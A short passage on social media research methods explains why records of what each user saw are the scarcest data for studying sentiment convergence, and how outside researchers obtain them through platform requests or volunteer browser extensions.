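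The scarcest data are records of what each user saw. Without them, a researcher can test whether a cohort's sentiment converged but can't tell whether its members were moving toward the sentiment of the people they read. Platforms hold these records, along with the dates on which ranking changes reached each user. Outside researchers have to request the records or recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that logs what they see.
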